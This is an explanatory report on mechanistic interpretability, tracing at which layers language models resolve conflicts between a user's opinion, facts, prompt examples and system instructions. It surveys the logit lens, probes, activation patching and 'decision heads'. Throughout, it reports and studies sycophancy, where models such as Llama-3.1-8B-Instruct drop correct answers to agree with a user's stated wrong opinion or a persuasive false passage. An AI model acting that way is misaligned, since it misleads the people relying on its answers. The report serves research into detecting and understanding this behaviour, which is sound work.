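# Where in a language model's layers conflicts between instructions and other goals are resolved

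## Competing goals in a language model and how researchers locate a decision by layer

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces text by passing a prompt through a series of processing steps called layers. A user's request often conflicts with the facts, the developer's goals or the model's safety training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Researchers can use methods from this field to investigate at which layers one goal overrides another.

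*Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A model receives a chemistry question with four options and correctly answers (D), helium. The user then repeats the question and adds, without argument or evidence, "I believe the answer is (B)", and the model answers (B), hydrogen. Researchers call this sycophancy, which here means giving up a correct answer to agree with a user's stated opinion. Chen and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on questions it had answered correctly even after they reordered the options. On 32.8% of those questions, the model changed its answer in response to at least one of the three possible wrong opinions.

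Researchers have studied four kinds of conflict layer by layer. The first is between opinion and fact. The second is between request and refusal, where a user asks for something that training has taught the model to decline, such as instructions for a weapon. The third is between the user and the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions at the start of a conversation. For example, the developer demands replies in French and the user asks for English. The fourth is between context and memory, as when a passage in the prompt gives the wrong capital for a country whose capital the model learned in training. The four may not work alike inside the model. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) cite earlier work that found attention heads that settle conflicts between context and memory for facts such as world capitals, but they doubt that the result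 applies even to other domains of knowledge.

There are three competing views on where a language model resolves conflicts between goals. The first is that the choice happens in late layers, where a preference for the user's option displaces the preference for the factual one shortly before the output. Wang and colleagues interpret their results on sycophancy this way. The second is that attention heads make the choice earlier by selecting which information reaches the answer. Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) argue for this view in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, for prompts that contain a persuasive but false passage. The third is that the choice has no single location, and many components at many depths each contribute part of the outcome.

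### What happens between prompt and answer

A model first cuts text into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four of them for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, point out. Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers that runs to hundreds of entries in small models and to tens of thousands in the largest. Every layer then adds something to that vector. The running total at one token position is the residual stream, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as simply the sum of the original token vector and everything that the layers so far have put in:

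$$r_i^{(\ell)} = r_i^{(\ell-1)} + \sum_h a_i^{(\ell,h)} + m_i^{(\ell)}$$

Here $r_i^{(\ell)}$ is the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{(\ell,h)}$ is the output of attention head $h$ in that layer, and $m_i^{(\ell)}$ is the output of the layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron).

Each layer adds to the residual stream rather than replacing it, so information stays there until a later component cancels it. A single attention head typically works with only 64 or 128 dimensions of a much larger vector, which leaves room for separate signals that don't interfere with each other. When the correct answer conflicts with the user's opinion, both can therefore be present in the same vector at the same layer, and finding one of them there doesn't show which will determine the model's output.

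An attention head copies information from earlier token positions to the current one. (It can never copy from later positions, because the architecture forbids it.) Leaving out some scaling, its output is

$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, r_j$$

The weights $\alpha_{ij}$, which add up to 1, determine where the head attends, and the matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what it copies from there. Elhage and colleagues showed that these two operations are separable. If a head copies the label of whichever answer option it attends to, and something in the prompt moves its attention from (D) to (B), the head will output "B" even though its copying has not changed. Sun and colleagues report heads of this kind.

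The MLP works on each position separately, transforming the information already there, and cannot bring in information from other positions. According to one well-known hypothesis, MLPs in the middle layers supply stored facts, so that a vector for "Eiffel Tower" picks up information about Paris. Elhage and colleagues had much less success explaining MLPs than attention heads, but researchers can still test whether an MLP affects an answer without knowing what it computes.

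After the last layer, the unembedding step turns the final vector at each position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The first token of the reply comes from the position of the last prompt token. Chen and colleagues end their prompts with a half-finished reply, "I believe the answer is (", so that the next token has to be the chosen letter. The information that decides between helium and hydrogen must therefore be in that position's vector by the final layer, and only attention can bring it there from earlier positions. Many studies measure the last prompt token for this reason, since it lets researchers ask at which layer the model decides.

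Results about the last prompt token have two limitations. First, the model may already have combined information from both sides of a conflict at other positions. In the factual questions that Sun and colleagues use, the persuasive passage comes before the answer options, so it can influence the vectors for the options before the last position copies anything from them. Second, one pass through the layers produces only one token. For a longer reply, the model appends that token to the text and runs again, so a result about the last prompt token concerns only the first token of the reply.

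### Tools that read the activations

Researchers call the vectors inside a running model its activations. They use some tools only to read activations, and others to change them and see how the output changes.

The logit lens reads a middle layer by applying the unembedding step to it ahead of time:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, \mathrm{Norm}(r_T^{(\ell)})\big)$$

where $T$ is the last position, $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and Norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its real output. The result is the answer that the model would give if processing stopped at layer $\ell$. Chen and colleagues restrict the softmax to the four answer letters, which makes 0.25 the mark of no preference. If "B" stands at 0.8 in some layer, then that layer holds "B" in output-ready form.

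A reading of 0.25 is far less informative. The layer may hold the user's opinion in a form that later heads can use but the unembedding step cannot translate, so the lens does not show it. A high reading can also mislead, because a token that ranks first at layer 10 may not rank first in later layers, as Lincroft and colleagues warn. Readings from the first layers are hard to trust. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that tokens outside the thousand most frequent dominated the top guesses there, most likely because the lens fails to decode such early vectors. The tuned lens, a variant that learns a separate translation for each layer, gave mostly common tokens.

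Direct logit attribution applies the same idea to a single component. Since the residual stream is a sum and the logits depend on it almost linearly, a researcher can multiply one head's output by the unembedding entry for a token to get the head's direct contribution to that token's logit. A head that adds 1.5 to the logit of "B" and subtracts 0.5 from that of "D" shifts the balance by 2 in favour of hydrogen. The method measures only direct effects, so a head whose output matters only because a later head uses it can score close to zero, even when the answer depends heavily on it.

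A linear probe tests whether a model's activations contain a piece of information, even if it is not in a form ready for output. The researcher collects activations from many prompts, labels them (for example, by whether the user favours answer A, B, C or D) and fits a simple classifier that predicts the label from the activation vector. Good accuracy on new prompts means that the information is present and easy to extract, but it may also mean that the probe has memorised something incidental, such as which words occurred. Researchers guard against this with control tasks that give words random labels, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains. Chen and colleagues use a related check, in which they shuffle the answer labels, refit the probe twenty times and take the average accuracy as the baseline.

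A clean probe result does not show that the model uses the information the probe finds. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) therefore describes probes as a way to shortlist layers and heads for tests that intervene on them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count with high accuracy from activations at the objects' positions, but changing those activations no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, changing the activations flipped the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count.

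### Tools that change the activations

Activation patching is the main causal test. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs. The researcher first runs the model on one prompt ("The Eiffel Tower is in") and stores the activations. The second run uses a closely matched prompt ("The Colosseum is in"), and the third repeats the second with one activation replaced by its stored counterpart. If the model now answers "Paris", that activation carried the difference between the prompts. The researcher can replace the whole residual stream at one position or the output of a single head or MLP, and usually repeats the test across all layers.

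For sycophancy the two prompts are the plain question and the question with the user's opinion. Let $\Delta$ be the logit of the plain answer minus the logit of the answer that the user named, so that $\Delta$ is positive when the model favours helium. Chen and colleagues then express the effect of a patch at layer $\ell$ as a share of the gap between the two runs:

$$\text{score}(\ell) = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}(\ell) - \Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{target}}}$$

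Here, the target run, which receives the patch, is the run with the opinion. For example, if $\Delta$ is +4 in the plain run, −2 in the opinion run, and +1 after patching, the score is (1 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 3/6 = 0.5, so the patch has undone half of the opinion's effect. A score of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the plain run's preference.

A high score at layer 20 shows that the decisive difference had reached the patched vector by that layer. An earlier layer may have produced it, since the vector includes the results of every layer below. At the last position, the score must reach 1 by the end of the network because replacing the final vector replaces the output, so the informative part of the curve is where it starts to rise.

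The direction of patching also matters. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) separates two tests. Patching plain activations into the opinion run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the plain answer. Patching opinion activations into the plain run tests whether the plain activations they replace were necessary for that answer. A study that runs only one of these tests can miss relevant components. If the model needs two heads to answer helium, restoring only one has no effect, but disrupting either one impairs the answer. If either head is enough by itself, restoring one brings the answer back, but disrupting one changes nothing.

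Patching also traces only the difference between the two prompts. Chen and colleagues therefore add a third prompt that contains no opinion but swaps the labels of two options, so that helium becomes (B). The correct letter changes there without any opinion being involved, so comparing the two cases separates the processing of an opinion from looking up an answer. A poorly chosen comparison can give misleading results. Zhang and Nanda re-examined an earlier result that located factual recall in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, at a clear peak around layer 16. The original experiment had corrupted the second prompt with random noise. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the subject with a similar one instead, the peak was no longer prominent.

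The choice of scale has a similar effect. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit differences to probabilities, because a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability. Sun and colleagues report changes in probability, so their figures are not directly comparable with a normalised score. Logit differences can also mislead, because a patch that only damages the model makes the logits of all the options more equal, which can look like partial recovery.

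Ablation is a cruder method, in which the researcher removes a component's output and observes how the model's behavior changes. Li and Janson (2024) note in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability* that studies do this differently, some substituting zeros and others adding noise, with no agreement on best practice. Setting a head's output to zero deletes everything the head does, including work unrelated to the conflict, whereas a patch between two matched prompts changes only what differs between them. Researchers can also remove a single direction from the vector, such as one found by a probe. This is a standard way to check whether the model relies on the information the probe can read.

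Ablation can also understate a component's importance, because some models contain backup heads that take over when a main head is missing. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda discuss, these backups compensated for about 70% of the lost contribution. A head may therefore look unimportant in an ablation test even though it produces most of the effect when the model runs intact.

Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations and leaves the rest unchanged: $r' = r + c\,v$, where $v$ is a direction such as "agrees with the user" and $c$ sets the strength. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) notes that the direction often comes from a probe. If steering at layer 14 makes a sycophantic model return to helium, then a push at that layer can change the outcome. The model may not normally settle the conflict there, however, because a strong enough push may work at places that play no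 part in ordinary processing. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) lists effectiveness, faithfulness and selectivity (whether the added vector changes only what it should) as open questions about steering.

### Stages of a decision, and what "early" means

The question "Where does the model decide?" can refer to any of three stages. In detection, the model represents a relevant fact about the input, such as that a request is harmful or that this user favours (B). In routing, attention heads determine which of the competing pieces of information reaches the position that produces the answer. In writing the output, the winning response takes output-ready form, so the logit lens can show it. Probes are suited to detection and the logit lens to writing the output, so the stage a study finds depends partly on the tool it uses.

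Chen and colleagues use "answer retrieval" to mean writing the output, in this report's terms. They use "opinion registration" to mean the arrival of the user's opinion at the last position in a form that the logit lens cannot show, which is part of routing.

The commitment point is the layer after which changing the competing signal no longer changes which side wins. Researchers can look for it by erasing the user's opinion at the tokens where it was stated, trying each layer in turn. If they erase it at an early enough layer, the model goes back to answering helium. From some layer onwards, erasing it makes no difference because later token positions have already copied the information. Erasure therefore has less effect at deeper layers, unlike patching the last position, which has more.

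The three views predict different commitment points. If late layers settle the conflict, the commitment point should be close to the layer where the logit lens first shows a winner. If attention settles it earlier, erasing the opinion should stop having an effect while the logit lens still shows no preference. If resolution is spread out, erasing the opinion may lose its effect gradually over many layers, with no sharp commitment point.

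Comparing such findings across models requires relative depth, the layer number divided by the total number of layers, so that layer 16 of 32 is 0.5. Some papers number layers from zero and others from one, so a difference of one layer means little. Verbal descriptions of depth are much less reliable. For example, a head in layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is "early" in one paper and "mid-to-late" in another. Chen and colleagues call a head "early" if it comes before the answer appears, which in that model includes everything up to layer 16, the middle of the network. In Gemma-2-9B-it, a Google model with 42 layers, the same rule includes everything up to layer 27, a relative depth of 0.64. Wang and colleagues call layers 16 to 19 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct "mid-to-late" and place the turning point towards the user's opinion at about layer 19, a relative depth of 0.59. Sun and colleagues describe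 a head in layer 17 of their Llama-3 model as "mid-layer".

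## The view that conflicts are settled in late layers

On this view, the early and middle layers produce the candidate answers and the late layers determine which one wins. When the user favours hydrogen and the model's training favours helium, the residual stream can carry both answers for many layers before the late layers strengthen one enough to put it ahead. Researchers have found this pattern in several kinds of conflict. Most of their evidence comes from the logit lens. They also use probes to show that both candidates are present, and ablation or patching to show that late components affect the outcome.

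### False examples in the prompt

The idea goes back to work on few-shot prompts, which give a model several worked examples before the real question. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models examples with systematically wrong labels. In their toy dataset, a prompt might label tomato, garlic and kale as "sport". When the model is then given "beet", it can answer "plant/vegetable" based on its training or "sport" based on the examples. The researchers applied the logit lens at every layer of 11 models, mainly on 14 text classification datasets, and compared accuracy after correctly and incorrectly labeled examples.

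In the early layers, accuracy was similar whether the prompt's examples were true or false. It diverged at what Halawi and colleagues call the critical layers, rising further after true examples and falling after false ones. In GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers, the divergence came between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. They call the decline "overthinking" because answers taken from an earlier layer would have been more accurate. Removing everything after layer 16 of GPT-J raised accuracy after false examples from 37.4% to 47.7%, and lowered it after true examples only from 65.5% to 64.0%.

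In GPT-J, late attention heads caused most of the loss in accuracy after false examples. Removing only these heads brought accuracy to 47.6%, whereas removing only the late MLPs brought it to 38.0%. Halawi and colleagues then identified five "false induction heads", which attend to earlier examples of the same class as the current input and copy their labels. Removing these five cut the accuracy gap between true and false examples by 38.9% on average. In GPT-NeoX-20B, a larger model, removing the late heads slightly lowered accuracy after false examples, from 45.2% to 44.4%.

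Later work has both used and complicated this result. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) reports overthinking on every task tested and uses early stopping as a safeguard against misleading context. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, give a reason for caution about removing late heads. They prompted models with sums such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, where the user wants the model to add one to the correct answer. In Gemma-2-9B, six heads carried this "+1" rule from the examples to the new sum, and one of the strongest was in layer 39 of 42. Replacing the outputs of these heads with their outputs on ordinary addition cut accuracy on the modified sums from 86% to zero. Late heads that let the prompt overrule training can therefore be necessary for doing what the user wants.

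Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, found a clear case of late reversal. All eight examples were labeled "cat", and the test item described a dog. In Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, the logit lens showed the correct answer almost 100% of the time at layers 9 to 11, and never by layer 14. With balanced labels, accuracy also fell in the upper layers, but only to 49%. Not all of the reversal's causes were late, however. The two conditions already differed measurably at layer 3, and the five attention layers that together restored 89% of the lost probability included layers 7, 9 and 10. Layer 14 alone restored only 6.7%.

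Copying a single false label isn't a full explanation either. When Liu labelled the examples with a mixture of nonsense words such as "foo" and "vex", so that there was no single label to copy, models still put 42–67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog".

### A user's opinion against the facts

Wang and colleagues applied similar methods to sycophancy. They tested seven models, each with roughly seven or eight billion parameters, on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects. They placed a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B" before each question, always naming a randomly chosen wrong option. The models agreed with the wrong opinion on an average of 63.7% of questions, with a range of 46.6% to 95.1%.

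These rates include questions that a model would have got wrong anyway, so they are not comparable with the 32.8% that Chen and colleagues measured on questions the model had reliably answered correctly. Three of the seven models (Falcon, OPT and Pythia) are base models, which are not trained to follow instructions. When they agree, they may be doing little more than repeating a letter from the prompt, much as models copy false labels.

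To find where the preference appears, Wang and colleagues read the logits of the four options at each layer and computed a decision score for the correct answer and for the user's answer:

$$DS(x) = \frac{l_x - l_{\text{low}}}{l_{\text{high}} - l_{\text{low}} + \epsilon}$$

Here $l_x$ is the logit of option $x$, $l_{\text{low}}$ and $l_{\text{high}}$ are the lowest and highest of the four logits at that layer, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the logits of A to D are 2, 6, 1 and 5, then B scores 1 and D scores (5 − 1)/(6 − 1) = 0.8. Dividing all four logits by 100 would give almost the same scores. The decision score therefore shows where an option's logit falls between the lowest and highest, but not how large the gaps between the logits are.

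In layers 1 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the scores were similar with and without the opinion, and neither answer scored clearly higher. The scores diverged around layers 16 to 19, a relative depth of 0.50 to 0.59, where the model began to favor the user's answer if the opinion was present and the correct answer if it was not. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, the shift came at layer 22, a relative depth of 0.79.

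Wang and colleagues describe this as an override of learned knowledge, which does not quite match their curves. When the prompt contained the opinion, the correct answer never gained a strong lead for later layers to reverse. In the experiments with false examples, however, middle layers often favoured the correct answer before later ones reversed that preference. The absence of a strong lead is weaker evidence for a late decision than such a reversal, because an earlier step may have prevented the lead from forming. That is more plausible here because the opinion came before the question, so the vectors for the question and the options could incorporate information from it long before the last token.

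A second measure compared the whole output distribution that the logit lens reads from each layer. If $P$ is the distribution for the plain question and $Q$ the one for the question with the opinion, their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

$$D_{KL}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_t P(t) \log \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

where $t$ runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they differ. It stayed negligible through the early and middle layers and rose sharply near the end. Wang and colleagues infer two stages, in which the output preference shifts first and a deeper change in the model's representations follows. However, both measures depend on the logit lens, so a low divergence at layer 12 does not show that the underlying vectors are alike.

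The paper is also inconsistent about where the divergence peaks in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It gives layer 23 (relative depth 0.72) when describing the curve, but layer 32 (relative depth 1.0) when choosing a layer for patching. Layer 23 may be roughly where the divergence starts to rise, since a related comparison in the paper shows negligible divergence until about layer 24.

The patching experiment used layer 32 in Llama and layer 27 in Qwen. Patching activations from the plain question into the run that included the opinion reduced Llama's sycophancy by 36%. The reverse patch raised it to 47% on plain questions. But layer 32 is Llama's last, and a patch there comes close to replacing the answer itself, so the experiment provides little evidence about where the choice was made.

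Wang and colleagues also varied who held the opinion. First-person prompts ("I believe...") produced 13.6% more agreement on average than third-person prompts ("They believe..."), and the difference appeared in all seven models. In Llama, the results for both versions stayed close to those for the plain question until about layer 24, after which the first-person version diverged faster and further. This fits the view that conflicts are settled in late layers, though the same reservation about the lens applies.

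Claims of expertise, however, changed agreement by at most 4.4% within any model, and Wang and colleagues conclude that models ignore authority. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen found the opposite with medical questions in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026). The earlier paper's appendix hints at this too. In its third-person prompts, Llama agreed with a beginner 24% of the time and with an expert 35%, and Qwen's rates were almost the same.

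The late pattern may also depend on model size. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, used the logit lens to compare trials in which a model gave in to a user's false belief with trials in which it resisted. In Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, the difference between the two peaked at relative depths of 0.73 and 0.94, then shrank by about half before the output, which is consistent with a late override. In Llama-3.1-70B, it was largest at the final layer, with no earlier peak. Pandey interprets this as evidence that larger models spread the override over many layers. But the three models come from different families, so something other than size may explain the result, and a steady rise towards the last layer doesn't rule out a late decision.

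*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) suggests the opposite about model size, though it studies ordinary problem-solving rather than conflicts with a user. In reasoning models derived from DeepSeek-R1, the late-layer rise in the answer's probability was more pronounced at 32 billion parameters than at 7 billion. On one task, removing the answer's direction from the 32-billion model's activations changed whether the model was correct in up to 55% of cases, and the effect clearly peaked in late layers. The paper does not claim that this late-layer pattern holds for all tasks.

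### Two rules in the prompt, or two facts in memory

If a late stage chooses between candidates, probes should find both candidates in earlier layers. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, tested this in four models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. In one task, the model is given examples such as "8 ? 6 = 14" and must infer which operation the question mark stands for. The researchers changed one example to follow a different operation, so that most examples still pointed to the right one. The question mark has no meaning outside the examples, so neither candidate comes from the model's memory.

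A single bad example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average across the study's two tasks, and by as much as 58. When Qwen3-4B switched from a right answer to a wrong one, the wrong answer followed the operation in the altered example 81% of the time, so the errors were not simply the result of confusion.

Linear probes could decode both the correct operation and the wrong one from the activations, most clearly from about layer 5 to layer 20. The logit lens showed almost no probability for either until late layers, where both rose together. In the last layer that Jiao and colleagues plot, the correct operation had an average probability of 0.39 and the wrong one 0.22. With no bad example, the figures were 0.53 and zero. This is the best direct evidence that candidates coexist, and it shows that the losing candidate may still be present at the output.

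Jiao and colleagues call the two phases conflict creation and conflict resolution, and they looked for attention heads that serve each. "Vulnerability heads", mostly in early to middle layers, attend strongly to one example and change their output a great deal when that example changes. The score for head $h$ and example $p$ multiplies the two properties:

$$V_h(p) = A_h(p) \cdot \frac{\lVert o_h^{\text{corrupt}} - o_h^{\text{clean}} \rVert}{\lVert o_h^{\text{clean}} \rVert}$$

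$A_h(p)$ is head $h$'s average attention to the tokens of example $p$, and $o_h$ is the head's output, taken with and without the altered example. "Susceptible heads" are those whose direct support for the correct operation over the wrong one drops most when the altered example is present. They are mostly in late layers.

Removing a few vulnerability heads, which are in early layers, or a few susceptible heads, which are in late layers, improved performance, while removing random heads made it worse. The largest relative improvements were 11.1% from removing vulnerability heads in Llama-3.2-3B and 10.3% from removing susceptible heads in Qwen3-0.6B. In Qwen3-4B, removing either kind gave an improvement of less than 2%. The susceptible heads were more general across tasks. In Qwen3-4B, 10 of the top 20 also ranked in the top 20 on a second task, which involved invented words, compared with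 4 of the top 20 vulnerability heads. This would be expected if early heads handle the particular material and late heads choose in a more general way.

The case for a late resolution phase has two weaknesses. First, Jiao and colleagues found the susceptible heads with direct logit attribution, which measures only a head's direct effect on the output and so favours late heads. They rejected activation patching, arguing that repairing an early head removes the conflict before any later head can resolve it, but this assumes the two-phase division that the experiment is meant to establish. Second, they found that removing vulnerability heads made the late heads less susceptible, so the apparent late choice depends partly on what earlier heads pass on.

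Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, offer causal evidence without replacing the model's final vector. They trained four models on invented biographies, some of which gave the same person two different universities, and trained comparison models on only one version. In the two 48-layer GPT-2 XL models, uncertainty about the next token fell similarly until layer 40, then rose only in the model that had learned both facts.

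The researchers then copied the output of a single attention layer from the sister model into the conflicted one. At layer 14 of Llama-3.2-1B, this flipped the answer in 61.9% of cases. Since the patch left the rest of the residual stream alone, this shows that a late attention layer can change the answer by itself. The method was less effective on real-world facts, where patching the best layer flipped 42.5% of answers in Llama-3.2-1B and 14.1% in GPT-2 XL. But Pham and colleagues studied facts that compete in memory, and a conflict with a user may be resolved differently because one side of it has to come from another part of the prompt.

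### How late is "late", and what would test the view

The table collects the layers at which the logit lens shows the two sides, or the conflicted and unconflicted runs, coming apart.

| Conflict | Model | Layer | Relative depth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False examples against training | Pythia-6.9B | 9 of 32 | 0.28 | Halawi and colleagues |
| False examples against training | Llama-2-7B | 13–17 of 32 | 0.41–0.53 | Halawi and colleagues |
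| False examples against training | GPT-J | 13–14 of 28 | 0.46–0.50 | Halawi and colleagues |
| User's opinion against fact | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 16–19 of 32 | 0.50–0.59 | Wang and colleagues |
| User's opinion against fact | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22 of 28 | 0.79 | Wang and colleagues |
| Physician's hint against fact | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17 of 32 | 0.53 | Joswin and colleagues |
| Physician's hint against fact | Gemma-2-9B-it | 28 of 42 | 0.67 | Joswin and colleagues |
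| Physician's hint against fact | Qwen3-8B | 29 of 36 | 0.81 | Joswin and colleagues |
| Two memorised facts | GPT-2 XL | 40 of 48 | 0.83 | Pham and colleagues |

The studies define the point of separation differently, so small gaps between rows mean little. The overall range is still wide, and in several models the preference starts to form around or before the middle of the network. "Late" often means only that the change follows a stretch of layers where the lens shows no preference.

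Under the late view, unlike its rivals, changing the signal from either side should still be able to change the winner until late in the network. In the chemistry example, weakening the signal for hydrogen at a relative depth of 0.7 should make the model answer helium, even if it would otherwise have answered hydrogen.

For this test, a researcher has to erase the opinion at the tokens that state it and also change the signal that attention has copied to the last position, because later layers may still use that copy to compare both candidates. The second change must leave the rest of the vector intact, for example by removing only the direction that a probe uses to read the opinion. If the winner still changes at that depth, the result strongly supports the late view. If neither change affects the winner and the lens still shows no preference, the late layers are only writing out a choice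 that the model has already made.

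## The view that attention settles conflicts before the answer forms

On this view, attention heads select one side of the conflict before the logit lens can show it, and the late layers then turn that selection into a high score for a particular token. The best evidence comes from experiments that change where a head attends but not the information it can copy from each position. If this change restores the correct answer, the model did not need a separate late stage to resolve the conflict.

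### Choosing a letter when nothing conflicts

Models appear to answer ordinary multiple-choice questions this way. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) asked three models questions such as what colour corn is. One prompt listed "yellow" under A and another listed it under B. The researchers copied the last token's vector from one prompt into the other, one layer at a time. In Olmo 0724 7B Instruct, an open model with 32 layers, copying the vector at layer 24 decisively switched the predicted letter, and no later layer undid the switch. A single attention head in that layer produced most of the effect.

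The logit lens showed the largest rises in the chosen letter's score only at layers 26 and 29. MLPs raised the scores of all four letters together, so they did little to separate the options. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that a model needs a couple of layers to turn its selection into a higher score for a token.

When the options had unusual labels, late layers did more than amplify. With Q, Z, R and X in place of A to D, Olmo first gave some probability to the old letters and switched to the new labels at layer 29. One possible explanation in the paper is that layer 24 encodes the position of the chosen option and layer 29 encodes its label. A late change in the leading token can therefore be a change of label after the model has already chosen an option.

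An earlier paper, *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), found a similar division of labour in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. "Content gatherer" heads bring information from the text of the correct option to the last position, and later "correct letter" heads use it to pick out the matching letter. Neither study involved a user with a wrong opinion, but they suggest that an opinion or argument could change which option the selecting head attends to and leave the rest of the process as it was.

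### How a persuasive passage redirects a head

Sun and colleagues found this kind of redirection in four models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They used 489 factual questions with four options each. The system prompt told the model to put accuracy above agreement with the user. The user's message then gave a passage arguing for a wrong answer, followed by the options. Each question had nine versions of this passage, which appealed to credibility, emotion or logic. When a model had answered correctly without the passage, adding it led to a wrong answer in 34% of cases for Gemma-3-12B, 47% for Llama-3-8B and 63% for OLMo-2-7B.

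To find the attention heads responsible, the researchers kept only cases where the model clearly switched from the correct answer to the one the passage supported, which left 277 pairs of question and passage for Llama-3. They then replaced the output of one head at a time, at the last position, with that head's output from the prompt without persuasion. Restoring the output of head 24 in layer 17 (L17H24) raised the probability of the correct answer by 47.28 percentage points on average, compared with 12.00 for the next best head.

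L17H24 attends mainly to the options, especially to the line break after each one, where the model has already gathered information about the whole option. Its output clusters around four points, one for each option. Three dimensions capture about 85% of the variation in the output. Patching only those three restored as much probability as patching the whole output, and patching the rest did almost nothing. Sun and colleagues call L17H24 a decision head, but on their account it passes on the identity of whichever option it attends to rather than working out the answer.

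The key experiment separated where the head attends from what it copies. The researchers kept the persuaded run's information at every position and replaced only the attention that L17H24 gave to the list of options. This restored 42.10 percentage points of correct-answer probability, about nine-tenths of the effect of replacing the head's whole output. The table gives the results for all four models in the same unit.

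| Model | Decision head | Relative depth | Whole output restored | Attention alone restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | L17H24 | 0.53 | 47.28 | 42.10 |
| OLMo-2-7B | L18H19 | 0.56 | 36.42 | 27.05 |
| Gemma-3-12B | L29H11 | 0.60 | 65.72 | 56.87 |
| Qwen3-4B | L24H31 | 0.67 | 36.10 | 28.16 |
| Qwen3-4B | L24H29 | 0.67 | 28.36 | 19.93 |

Attention accounts for 70% to 89% of each head's effect, so persuasion also changes some of what the heads copy. Patching both of Qwen's heads at once restored about 80 points, more than the sum of their separate effects, so each head partly compensates for the other.

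### Why the head attends to the wrong option

A head assigns each earlier token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into attention weights. The score depends on the vector at the last position, $r_T$, the vector at the earlier token, $r_j$, and a matrix $W_{QK}$ that belongs to the head. Sun and colleagues found that they could approximate this calculation with one direction on each side:

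$$r_T^\top W_{QK}\, r_j \;\approx\; (u_q^\top r_T)\,(u_q^\top W_{QK}\, u_k)\,(u_k^\top r_j)$$

Here $u_q$ and $u_k$ are fixed directions of length 1 that the researchers fitted to each head. This rank-one approximation reduces the whole matrix to a single pair of directions. The first two factors are the same for every option, so together they only set how sharply the head distinguishes between options. The third factor is a single number for each option, and the option with the largest number gets the most attention.

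Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first two factors multiply to 3, and that the third factor is 0.1 for A, 0.4 for hydrogen (B), 0 for C and 1.0 for helium (D). The scores are then 0.3, 1.2, 0 and 3.0. If we ignore tokens outside the options, the softmax gives helium 78% of the attention and hydrogen 13%. Now suppose a persuasive passage raises hydrogen's third factor to 1.2 and lowers helium's to 0.6. Their scores become 3.6 and 1.8, so hydrogen gets 81% of the attention and helium 13%. The head now passes on "B", even though its weights and the vector at the last position have not changed.

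The approximation is good but not exact. For L17H24, it matched on average about three-quarters of the three tokens that received the most attention from the real head. To test causation, the researchers removed this feature from the information the head uses to direct its attention, then added it back strongly at one chosen option. Llama-3 then selected that option 56% of the time and Qwen3 90%, compared with 25% expected by chance. Random directions of the same strength had no effect. However, the researchers added the feature at eight times its usual variation, so the experiment shows that the feature can control the choice but is weaker evidence of how much it does so in real passages.

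To find where the passage changes this feature, Sun and colleagues rewrote the passages to remove the name of the wrong answer. For example, "Christopher Columbus was a skilled navigator" became "A person was a skilled navigator", and the model went back to the correct answer. They then swapped attention outputs between the two versions at the option tokens. Swaps several layers before the decision head had the most effect, and swaps in the layers just before it had much less.

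In some models, much of this seems to depend on only a few attention heads. In Llama-3, moving the outputs of eight earlier heads from the original prompt into the rewritten one reproduced 72% of the difference in correct-answer probability, and moving them the other way removed 46%. The figures were 32% and 26% in Qwen3, and 12% and 63% in Gemma-3. These exchanges lost much of their effect when the researchers held the decision head's attention fixed, which shows that the earlier heads acted largely by changing where that head attended.

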